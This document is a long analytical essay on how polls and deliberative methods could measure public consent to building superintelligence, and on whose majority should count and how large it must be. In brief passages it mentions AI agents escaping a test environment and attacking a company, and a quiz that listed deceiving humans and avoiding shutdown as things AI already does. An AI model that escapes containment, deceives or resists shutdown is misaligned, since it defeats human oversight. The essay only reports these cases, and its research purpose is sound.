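Suppose 60 percent of respondents say yes to building superintelligence, but 30 percent of respondents have no opinion and answer anyway. If people without an opinion say yes half the time, they contribute 15 points to the total. The other 45 points come from the 70 percent with opinions, so support among people with opinions, s, is 45/70, or 64 percent. If people without an opinion instead say yes 70 percent of the time, they contribute 21 points, and s is 39/70, or 56 percent. If s must reach 60 percent, the proposal passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though the poll results are the same.

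| Share with no opinion (q) | Support among people with opinions if r = 50% | If r = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 59% |
| 30% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

*All rows assume that 60 percent of respondents say yes.*

The direction of the correction depends on whether r is above or below Y. Random guesses between yes and no pull every result towards 50 percent, so they make a real majority look smaller than it is and a real minority look larger. Guesses that lean towards yes more strongly than the poll as a whole inflate support. When r equals Y, the correction is zero, however many people are guessing.

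The level of support also depends on whether the denominator is people with an opinion or all respondents. People who hold an opinion and support the proposal make up 45 percent of all respondents when s is 64 percent, and 39 percent when s is 56 percent. A campaign could truthfully claim a clear majority of people with an opinion while most of the public had either rejected the proposal or not formed a view. People with no opinion haven't bought in, which is a reason to keep them in the denominator.

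Some existing results are too lopsided for this to matter much. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent agreed with demonstrating control before building, 8 percent disagreed and 10 percent were not sure. Even if 40 percent of the sample had no opinion and all of them agreed, 70 percent of the rest would still have agreed.

Bryson Gillette's September 2026 figure of 58 percent opposed to building superintelligent AI is less secure. If 30 percent of respondents had no opinion and guessed, and half of them chose "oppose", opposition among the other respondents would be 61 percent. If 70 percent of the guessers chose "oppose", it would be 53 percent, and the majority would disappear once guessers made up 40 percent of the sample. Nobody has measured how many people guess when asked about superintelligence, or how their guesses split.

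### How many people are unsure about AI

Rethink Priorities raised this risk in its 2023 poll. It called the topic complicated and probably new to most respondents, and began a separate qualitative study of how people think about its questions. Yet only 9 percent chose "don't know" on regulating AI through a federal agency, and 2 percent gave no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm. If the topic was as unfamiliar as the organisation thought, some respondents who had no view must have chosen an answer anyway.

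In the 2026 surveys, the share of uncertain answers varied widely with the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey of a probability-based panel of about 1,300 American adults. In the February–March round, 33 percent were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 30 percent were not sure how AI would affect competition with China. But only 1 percent were not sure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about the right amount. (These figures include refusals.) It seems unlikely that almost everyone had a considered view of how much regulation there should be when a third couldn't say who should lead it.

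The AI Policy Institute's respondents were also less certain when they had to choose between policies. Ten percent were not sure about the statement on demonstrating control, but 20 percent were not sure whether they preferred a ban or no regulation.

Some questionnaires give uncertain people no suitable answer except the midpoint of the scale. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, with answers on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no "not sure" category. On whether creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, 37 percent chose "neither agree nor disagree", and on whether creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, 24 percent did. Presumably some of these people were torn and others had never considered the matter, but the scale gives both groups the same score.

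### What people think they are answering about

A respondent can also have a firm opinion about something other than what the pollster meant. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Chatbots were the most common answer at 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 percent and tools for images and videos at 7 percent. Robots and science fiction is the listed category closest to superintelligence, so a question that just says "AI" mostly measures views of something else.

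Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a more direct check. In an October 2025 survey of 500 American adults, 50 percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked the respondents what they had been picturing. Most had thought only about their own experience, and 62 percent of them agreed. Among the 36 percent who had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, only 31 percent agreed.

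This seems to fit Zaller and Feldman's view that people's answers depend on what comes to mind. If the share of people who thought about society rose from 36 to 70 percent, and each group kept answering as it did, overall agreement would fall from 51 to 40 percent. The interviews came after the answers, though, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. People who dislike AI may also be more likely to think about its effects on society.

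A survey about superintelligence has to supply a definition, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025. The definition reduces confusion, but someone who reads a paragraph about superhuman AI and then answers is still forming a view on the spot, much as people did with the Monetary Control Act, though with better information. The institute also measured respondents' engagement and understanding of the terms, which at least allows a comparison between people who followed the description and people who didn't.

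### Filters, retests and open questions

The simplest way to detect non-attitudes is a filter, which asks people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. In 1960, the Michigan interviewers read out each statement and asked, "Do you have any opinion on this or not?" A weaker version adds "don't know" to the listed answers. Schuman and Presser found that this typically raised the share who chose "don't know" by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 4.7 percent of respondents said they didn't know how liberal or conservative they were when the interviewer didn't offer that answer, compared with 22.4 percent when the interviewer did.

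Organisers could also use a filter to estimate the missing numbers in the correction, by giving a random half of the sample the plain question and the other half the filtered one. Suppose 60 percent say yes to the plain question, while in the filtered half 39 percent say yes and 30 percent say they have no opinion. Then q is 30 percent and s is 39/70, or 56 percent. The extra 21 points of support on the plain question must have come from the 30 percent without an opinion, so r is 21/30, or 70 percent. This works only if the filter removes exactly the people who have no opinion.

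Another way to check whether people have an opinion is to ask them the same question again a few weeks or months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 1,241 people after about four months. Between the two rounds, their answers had a correlation of 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on new data centres nearby, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. In Converse's model, the correlation equals the share of people with firm views if guessers and opinion-holders have the same spread of answers. Under those assumptions, about a third of the panel was guessing about AI's impact.

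But reports of how often people used AI had a correlation of only 0.66 between the two rounds, even though people know roughly how often they use it. Some had changed their habits, and others probably interpreted "a few times" and "many times" differently the second time. So imperfect consistency doesn't prove that people were guessing, which supports Achen's side of the argument. A retest of a superintelligence question should include a few factual questions like this one for comparison.

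Open questions show what people's answers are based on. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,087 American adults spoke their answers into a microphone. When asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six named AI companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. If the firm had asked them to rate each company from one to five, many of these people would probably have done so. To test buy-in, organisers could ask a random part of the sample to say in their own words what they would be agreeing to. Coders who don't know how each person answered the buy-in question could then judge whether the reply describes superintelligence.

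### The case against filters

Filters can exclude people who have an opinion but lack the confidence to state it. Smith lists shyness, politeness and a wish for privacy among the reasons people say "don't know". In the Michigan survey of 1956, about 60 percent of the answers that took no side came from people without an opinion, and 34 percent from people who were torn between the two sides.

People can hold a meaningful opinion without knowing the details. Smith's example is a free-market conservative who opposes a higher minimum wage without knowing the current rate. Similarly, someone could reject superintelligence because they think no company should hold that much power, even if they don't know how developers train AI models.

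The people a filter removes may also differ from those who remain. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 15 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month were not sure about its impact on the country, compared with 5 percent of heavy users. Non-users were also much more likely to expect a negative impact, at 54 percent against 29 percent of heavy users. If unsure non-users lean the same way as other non-users, a filter would remove potential opponents more often than potential supporters.

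The harm done by filtering out hesitant respondents depends on the denominator. If organisers count only people who pass the filter, losing hesitant opponents raises the percentage in favour. If they keep everyone in the denominator, losing hesitant opponents has no effect, since they would not have said yes anyway, but losing hesitant supporters lowers the percentage and makes the test harder to pass. That is probably the right way to err when the question is whether support is strong, provided that the organisers pre-register the rule.

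## What people think once they are informed

A filter question shows how many people have no opinion about superintelligence, but not what they would think if they learned more about it. To estimate that, researchers can compare people who know more with people who know less, use statistics to simulate a well-informed public, or brief a random sample of people and see whether their answers change.

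### Comparing people by what they know

The comparison needs only a quiz in the same survey as the opinion question. In its 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do. A high score meant 12 to 16 correct answers, and a low score meant seven or fewer. These were the groups' views of superhuman AI:

| Quiz score | Share of adults | Not bought in | Ambiguous | Bought in |
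|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| Moderate | 61% | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| Low | 15% | 49% | 20% | 23% |

If everyone answered as the high scorers did, the share not bought in would rise from 64 to 72 percent. High scorers were nonetheless more likely to consider abundance a good reason to develop the technology, at 71 percent compared with 54 percent of low scorers. But the groups differed more over the risks. Among high scorers, 79 percent thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers.

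Age, rather than knowledge, may explain the gap. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, while more than a third of the low scorers were under 35, and people who were not bought in also tended to be older. Sex and education probably have the opposite effect, because men and graduates made up a larger share of both high scorers and people who had bought in than of the public as a whole.

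Another problem is that the quiz counted deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down among the things AI can already do. Those answers are defensible, but someone who distrusts AI could choose them without knowing anything about it. The two extra points would raise a moderate score of ten to a high score of twelve. Bryson Gillette could check how much this matters by rescoring the quiz without those items.

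Self-ratings seem to give the opposite result. Among people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Support was 39 percent among daily users, the same as among low scorers, and 52 percent among people who work in AI or machine learning.

The quiz and the self-rating identify different people as informed. About 80 percent of high scorers on the quiz described their knowledge as basic or working, rather than advanced or expert. A self-rating partly measures confidence. Daily use teaches people what AI does well, but someone can use a chatbot for hours without learning how models behave in safety tests. Liking AI is also a reason to use it often or to take a job in the industry, and people with those jobs have an income to protect.

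Still, AI workers presumably know things that a 16-item quiz doesn't cover, so their answers deserve some weight. They were also less permissive than one might infer from the 52 percent, because they supported heavy regulation more than any other approach. A campaign could claim the support of "informed" people by choosing whichever measure of knowledge suited it, so the organisers of a test would have to pre-register their definition.

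### Simulating a better-informed public

A simulation tries to separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of age, sex and education. Scott Althaus applied this method to American election surveys in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). In simplified form, the researcher fits the model

Pr(yes) = F(a + bK + cD + dKD)

to the survey answers. K is a respondent's knowledge score, D is a characteristic such as age, and F converts the sum into a probability. The last term allows knowledge to affect older and younger people differently. The researcher then gives every respondent the top knowledge score, leaves the other characteristics unchanged, and averages the predicted probabilities.

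Suppose half the population is young and half is old, but three quarters of well-informed people are old. Among well-informed people, 60 percent of the young and 76 percent of the old oppose superintelligence. A simple comparison puts informed opposition at 72 percent. The simulation weights the two age groups equally to match the population, which gives 68 percent.

The method can adjust only for what the survey measured. If distrust of large companies leads people both to read about AI and to oppose it, their opposition will wrongly appear to result from knowledge. The method also assumes that people who have never followed the subject would, once informed, think like well-informed people of the same age and education.

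Martin Gilens argued in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) that general political knowledge is a poor substitute for facts about the policy in question. In his experiments, he told randomly chosen respondents a relevant fact, such as whether crime had recently risen or fallen, before asking their opinion. These facts changed people's answers, especially among those who already knew the most about politics. People who score well on an AI quiz could therefore still change their minds after reading what scientists have agreed on.

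### Briefing a random sample

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, originated the deliberative poll in 1988, according to democracy.community. The organisers survey a random sample, then send it a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part, so the organisers can subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

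Meta and the Stanford lab held one of these polls in October 2023, on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108. Participants became more positive about AI in every country, and more of them could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (make things up).

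| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Correct on hallucination: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 39.5% | 60.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 29.1% | 45.5% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 34.0% | 49.6% |

This is consistent with the quiz results, because people can learn to like chatbots and still reject superintelligence. It is also uncertain how much of the change came from deliberation, because the comparison with the control group covers the specific proposals but not this general question. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent, so some may have come to like AI by using it.

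Participants' views on the proposals themselves mostly stayed the same. Compared with the control group, American participants changed their ratings significantly on four of about 36 proposals, and Spanish participants on eleven. At the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about two significant changes in each country. The largest change among Americans was a shift of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user.

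The sample was less random than the method requires. YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its opt-in panels, and about 9 percent of them took part. Weighting can correct for age and education but not for interest in AI or having a weekend free. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* identifies the heavy demand on participants' time as a general weakness of such events.

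More recent polls have covered other uses of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 members.

In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of using agents for high-stakes medical or financial tasks but more open to it if users had to approve the final action. Neither this announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives percentages from before and after the discussion. The lab also polled 300 Americans and 250 Indians on privacy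 and AI wearables, according to its *AI Wearables*.

Neither these polls nor the other projects in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* included questions about superintelligence. The polls show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in detail for a weekend, but they don't measure informed support for building superintelligence.

### When information drives people apart

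Few Americans knew of nanotechnology, but those who did were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. This made it seem likely that support would grow as more people heard about it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested that prediction in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) by giving balanced information to a random part of their sample.

The information divided people with different cultural values, who had held similar views without it. After reading it, those who favoured individualism and hierarchy became more positive, while those who favoured equality and community became more negative. The earlier surveys were probably misleading because people who already liked new technology were more likely to have heard of this one. That is a strong reason to distrust any forecast based only on comparing people who know more with people who know less,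 including a forecast that learning about AI will turn people against superintelligence.

Polarisation can also leave average support unchanged. If two groups of equal size both start at 50 percent support, and one rises to 80 percent while the other falls to 20 percent, overall support is still 50 percent.

Discussion may work better than reading alone. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* accepts that information sometimes backfires, but argues that moderated discussion among people with different views appears to reduce polarisation. Its evidence for this comes from face-to-face meetings, whereas the 2023 forum met by video. There, chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together, but Germans under 25 and older Germans moved further apart on whether chatbots should be humanlike. Anyone testing buy-in would therefore have to publish results for the main social and political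 groups as well as the average.

### Who writes the briefing

Critics of deliberative polls object that whoever writes the briefing can determine the answer. Focus groups on AI risk in the summer of 2026 support this worry. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two versions of a script arguing for safety rules. The July version relied on warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

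For the August groups, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. The change came from replacing one argument with another, but the size of the effect is unknown because the groups weren't a representative sample.

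Some of that influence is legitimate, because the attack happened and a briefing that left it out would be misleading. Describing the attack but no benefits would also mislead. Giving both sides equal space wouldn't guarantee fairness, because an organiser could pick weak arguments for one of them. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants rejected many of its claims about health, food and the economy. They may have been reacting more to a poor script than to the best case for AI.

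Outside reviewers can catch some of this. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefing, and academics and non-profit groups vetted the one on AI agents. But reviewers find it easier to correct an error than to notice an omission, and companies that sell AI were partners in both projects.

In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. A briefing that a developer pays for has the same problem, even if it is entirely accurate.

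The best protection against a slanted briefing is probably to let supporters and opponents each write their own case, and to test whether the presentation changes people's answers. The organisers could split the sample randomly in half and give each half a briefing edited by a different side from an agreed set of facts. If support is 63 percent in one half and 61 percent in the other, the choice of briefing made little difference. If it is 70 percent in one and 45 percent in the other, support depends heavily on the briefing, and the organisers can't report a single figure for informed opinion.

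Even a fair briefing would leave a gap between the sample and the rest of the public. Fishkin says deliberation overcomes "rational ignorance", because a person who is one voice in millions has little reason to study an issue, while a person in a group of ten has good reason to. People outside the sample would still have little reason to study it. If 65 percent of an informed sample supported superintelligence but only 40 percent of the public did, most people would not have agreed to it, and treating the sample's answer as the public's would overrule them.

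If an ordinary survey of the public showed support but an informed sample did not, the public's support would be weak evidence of consent, because it would seem to depend on people not knowing much. It therefore makes sense to require approval from both. If only the informed sample approves, supporters can publicise the briefing and the participants' reasons, then poll the public again.

### What a test could require

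A reasonable requirement for informed opinion could be a new deliberative poll on superintelligence, held after scientists have reported. The poll would need a probability sample, a control group and a briefing that both sides accept. Simulations could serve as a check, but they depend too much on assumptions to decide the result.

The poll would also have to be larger than most of those on AI so far. With 400 people and 60 percent support, the margin of error is about 5 points. Discussion makes it wider, because members of the same group influence each other. In groups of ten, a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers would multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. The 400 people would then provide as much information as 276 independent ones, and the margin would grow to nearly 6 points. With 2,000 participants, it would be 2.6 points. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports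 that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a forum on bullying in the metaverse, so a poll of 2,000 is feasible.

Organisers should measure what participants have learned, but they shouldn't discard the answers of people who fail a quiz. After the 2023 forum, half of the American participants still couldn't say what a hallucination was. Excluding them would have left a smaller and probably better-educated group that no longer represented the public.

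## Whose support would count

Organisers can't draw a random sample until they decide which population it should represent. Most Americans might approve of superintelligence while most people elsewhere reject it, and the letter doesn't say which public's approval it requires. A vote can't settle the question either, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

### A people cannot vote on who the people are

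The political theorist Frederick Whelan called the question of who belongs to a democratic electorate the boundary problem in 1983. If a country held a referendum on who should decide about superintelligence, it would first need an earlier referendum to choose the voters, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot determine who belongs to the group that practises it. Robert Dahl, who had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the problem, also doubted that democratic theory could solve it.

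Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the problem of deciding who should get a vote. People in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland voted on the Good Friday Agreement, while the British government represented people in Great Britain. An old-style unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called both boundaries arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and counting votes could not show which of them was right.

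The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people should define itself. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) recounts Dahl's reply that, on this view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. That seems a good reason to reject Schumpeter's answer. Song adds that the problem of whom to include is insoluble only if democracy is nothing more than a procedure. If people value democracy because it treats them as equals, they can use that value to help solve the problem.

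### People affected and people bound

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the all-affected principle would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on every decision. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes, so nobody can identify the affected people before choosing the electorate. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone who could possibly be affected by any outcome of any question that might reach the ballot. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that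 the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose.

If superintelligence could cause human extinction, or bring the abundance its proponents expect, then the actual decision to build it affects everyone, so the case for including everyone hardly needs Goodin's extreme version. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be one more commercial product could still favour a smaller electorate. The choice of electorate therefore depends partly on a forecast about the technology, and the public disagrees about such forecasts.

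Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Because extinction would affect everyone, that would mean roughly one vote per person worldwide on that risk. On economic effects, people in poor countries could get more weight than Americans do. In June 2026, 51 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. If they are right, the people with the most to lose live outside the countries building AI.

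The rival all-subjected principle says that the people who must obey a law should decide it. Arrhenius points out that a law binds people in the country and also anyone who would face prosecution if they went there and broke it. On this reading, an American ban on superintelligence binds a Kenyan engineer, because she could be prosecuted if she moved to California to build it. The principle would then also include everyone, not just people in America.

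The principle also fits imposing a ban better than lifting one. A ban restricts developers, so they can claim a say in it. Lifting it exposes other people to the consequences, but no law orders those people to do anything, so a strict reading would give the strongest claim to the companies that want to build superintelligence.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle can settle who should decide. Rejected suitors are deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse, but they get no vote on it. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, and argues that other people's interests often belong to the second question. For superintelligence, this could mean that one country decides but has to weigh the effects on foreigners. That arrangement is reasonable for most laws, but much less reassuring when the voters' misjudgment could kill those foreigners.

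### One nation

One argument for counting the support of a single nation is that states already have electorates, courts and governments that voters can remove. Song argues that political equality requires protected rights, access to information and a real chance to influence the result, as well as a vote, and that states are the institutions that can secure these. Citizens also need enough solidarity to listen to each other and accept defeat, and an electorate drawn afresh for each issue would have trouble developing that solidarity.

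Arrhenius offers a thought experiment against the view that existing states are the right electorates. The US government plans a nuclear test and can hold it over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. Americans vote by a large majority for the border. If that view is right, nobody has grounds to call the vote undemocratic. Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant was a real case of the same problem. It stood across the water from Copenhagen, but Danes had almost no say over its location.

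Superintelligence is a closely similar case, except that Americans would share the danger, so they would have a reason for caution that the voters in the thought experiment lacked. They could still accept the risk for profits and power that foreigners would not share.

A national test is the easiest to run, because pollsters can already reach a probability sample of American adults and a government could hold a referendum using its existing electoral rolls. Song's argument supports the right of Americans to decide American law, but an American result would not support a claim that humanity had agreed.

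### The countries that host the developers

A second candidate is the publics of the countries where the leading developers work, chiefly the US and China. Their governments can stop the work or let it continue, so their publics' agreement would matter in practice. Asking both publics would also show whether either wants superintelligence for its own sake or only fears that the other country will build it first. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Americans were three times as likely to think China is ahead in developing AI as to think the US is.

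Hosting a company has little to do with the right to expose others to risk. The host country's people may even have the most to gain, through jobs, tax revenue and military power. If American voters refused, a developer might also open a laboratory in a friendlier country and claim that country's support.

To prevent this, the organisers would have to set the list of countries by a rule, and allow additions but not replacements. They could include every country where a developer has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing. Sanders and Casar's bill uses 10^25 operations as the cut-off for its pause, though more countries will presumably pass that mark as computing gets cheaper. The public in each country would then answer the same question, and researchers would check each translation beforehand by having someone else translate it back.

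Surveys under censorship are hard to read, because respondents may hide critical views or may never have come across the arguments behind them.

### The world

The signatory who wanted a "global consensus" argued that everyone would share the risks. Arash Abizadeh gives a more theoretical reason in *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012). He rejects the assumption that a bounded people exists before politics and can therefore justify political power. If borders themselves need justification, a border alone doesn't justify denying a say to the people outside it.

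Song objects to a world electorate because of its size. Differences in money, education and free time already give some citizens more influence than others, and a global vote would magnify these differences. Solidarity would also be weaker among eight billion people. These objections are strong against a world parliament but weaker against a survey on a single question, because respondents don't have to govern together afterwards. Future generations also have a great deal at stake, but no survey can reach them, so only a proxy could represent them.

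A world survey would be feasible but laborious. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the US between January and April 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). It interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in ten, and used a probability-based panel in Australia. An organiser could use the same methods to ask about superintelligence but would have to add China, which Pew left out.

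The larger obstacle is that many people have barely heard of AI. Only 46 percent of Indians and 48 percent of Kenyans had heard or read even a little about it. Counting only people who have heard of AI would exclude many of the world's poorest people, but counting everyone would include many answers that don't reflect a real opinion.

### Where publics differ

Pew also surveyed 3,605 American adults in March 2025 and a separate sample of 5,023 in June. Across all 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. Countries differed much more on some questions than on others.

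| Answer | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | Greece, 22% | India, 89% | 67 |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | Kenya, 12% | Japan, 53% | 41 |
| More concerned than excited | South Korea, 16% | US and Italy, 50% | 34 |
| More excited than concerned | Canada, 9% | Israel, 29% | 20 |

People in different countries therefore differ most over whether to trust their own government. This matters for buy-in because people who say yes to a question about building superintelligence "under safeguards" are trusting whoever enforces those safeguards. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their country to regulate AI and 47 percent distrusted it.

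India's 89 percent is hard to interpret because only 46 percent of Indians had heard anything about AI. At least 43 percent must therefore have trusted their country to regulate a technology they didn't report having heard of. They were probably expressing confidence in the government generally. India's low level of concern, 19 percent, is also less informative than it looks, because about a quarter didn't answer that question.

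Another large survey, the AI Monitor by the polling company Ipsos, covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 52 percent of them said AI products made them nervous, two points more than the year before. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that in the following year's wave, almost equal numbers were excited and nervous, and often the same people were both. It also describes a regional divide, with people in Asia and Latin America more likely on average to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research, likewise describes people in China and India as often more positive than Americans and Britons.

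Pew found that 48 percent of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, almost the same as in the US, although Ipsos places Latin America among the more positive regions. The two surveys ask different questions. Ipsos asks about products and services, while Pew asks about AI's growing presence in daily life. The samples could also matter. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, and it found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI. An internet-only survey would therefore tend to make a country look more enthusiastic than it is.

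### Why general attitudes are a poor substitute

Pew Research Center's multi-country survey covered awareness, concern and trust, but not superintelligence. Its later *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is labeled "Global AI", but only Americans took part, and the questions released so far don't cover superintelligence either. The closest evidence comes from separate national polls.

In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60 percent favoured banning the development of AI models that are "smarter than human", and 87 percent backed laws that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (February 2025). At about the same time, Pew found that 39 percent of Britons were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Even if all of them favoured the ban, another 21 percent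 of the public must have favoured it without being more concerned than excited.

Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's June 2025 survey, but only 30 percent told the Future of Life Institute a few months later that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Estimating outright rejection from general concern would therefore give a figure 20 points too high in the US, compared with 21 points too low in Britain. Much of this difference comes from the questions, since the Future of Life Institute's survey let people choose development after proof of safety. So the polls don't show that Britons are more hostile to superintelligence than Americans are.

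People can also worry about AI and still want their country to lead in developing it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, while 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. In South Korea, 61 percent were equally concerned and excited about AI, but that doesn't show how they would answer a question about superintelligence.

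Researchers have begun to study the gap between general and specific views. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the US, on how their expectations about technology relate to their support for particular military and police uses of AI. A similar design would work for superintelligence. Researchers could ask the same people both the general and the specific questions and see how well the answers to one predict the answers to the other.

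### How the weights change the verdict

Even with perfect data from every country, someone would have to choose how to combine them to reach a verdict. Suppose people in four countries answer the same question about building superintelligence, and support from more than half counts as approval. Countries A and B host the developers. All figures are invented.

| Country | Adults | Support | Supporters | Hosts a developer |
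|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 60% | 540 million | Yes |
| B | 250 million | 52% | 130 million | Yes |
| C | 100 million | 35% | 35 million | No |
| D | 50 million | 40% | 20 million | No |

If countries are weighted by population, the proposal passes, because 725 million of the 1,300 million adults (56 percent) approve. If each country has one vote, it fails to get a majority, because A and B are in favour and C and D are against. If every developer country must agree, it passes, because C and D are not developer countries.

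If support in B falls from 52 to 48 percent, the population-weighted result falls only from 56 to 55 percent and still passes. But B now blocks the proposal under the developer rule because 10 million people, fewer than 1 percent of all the adults, changed their minds.

Each rule overrides people in a different way. Population weighting lets A decide almost alone, since it has more than two thirds of the adults. One country, one vote gives each adult in D 18 times the weight of an adult in A. The developer rule leaves out 150 million people, most of whom are opposed. This proposal would fail under a double majority, which Switzerland and Australia require in constitutional referendums.

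A published average can depend on one of these choices even when the choice isn't stated. Pew's medians count each country equally, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has the same influence on them as Greece, with about 10 million. In the example, the median level of support is 46 percent, which looks like a rejection even though most of the adults approve.

The choice also affects how many people to interview in each country. With 1,000 respondents in each of the four countries, the population-weighted result has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, mostly because A's sample is weighted so heavily. Dividing the same 4,000 interviews in proportion to population would cut the margin to about 1.5 points, but leave only about 150 respondents in D. For the developer rule, any extra interviews should go to B, because a sample of 1,000 there has a margin of about 3 points, which is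 too wide to tell 52 percent from 48.

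## How large the majority would have to be

In the four-country example, support from more than half counted as approval. Anyone who wants a higher threshold has to answer a well-known mathematical argument for a simple majority.

### The argument for half

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

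- Decisiveness. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, and a tie counts as a result.
- Anonymity. Only the number of votes matters, not who cast them.
- Neutrality. The rule treats both options alike, so if 55 votes are enough to allow superintelligence, 55 are enough to ban it.
- Positive responsiveness. Gaining votes never hurts an option, and if the result is a tie, one person who switches sides breaks it.

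Requiring a two-thirds majority to allow building superintelligence is not neutral between allowing it and banning it. Among 100 voters, 34 could keep a ban that the other 66 wanted to end. If the law instead required two thirds to impose a ban, 34 voters could keep superintelligence legal against the wishes of the other 66. The same opinions could therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on which option is the default.

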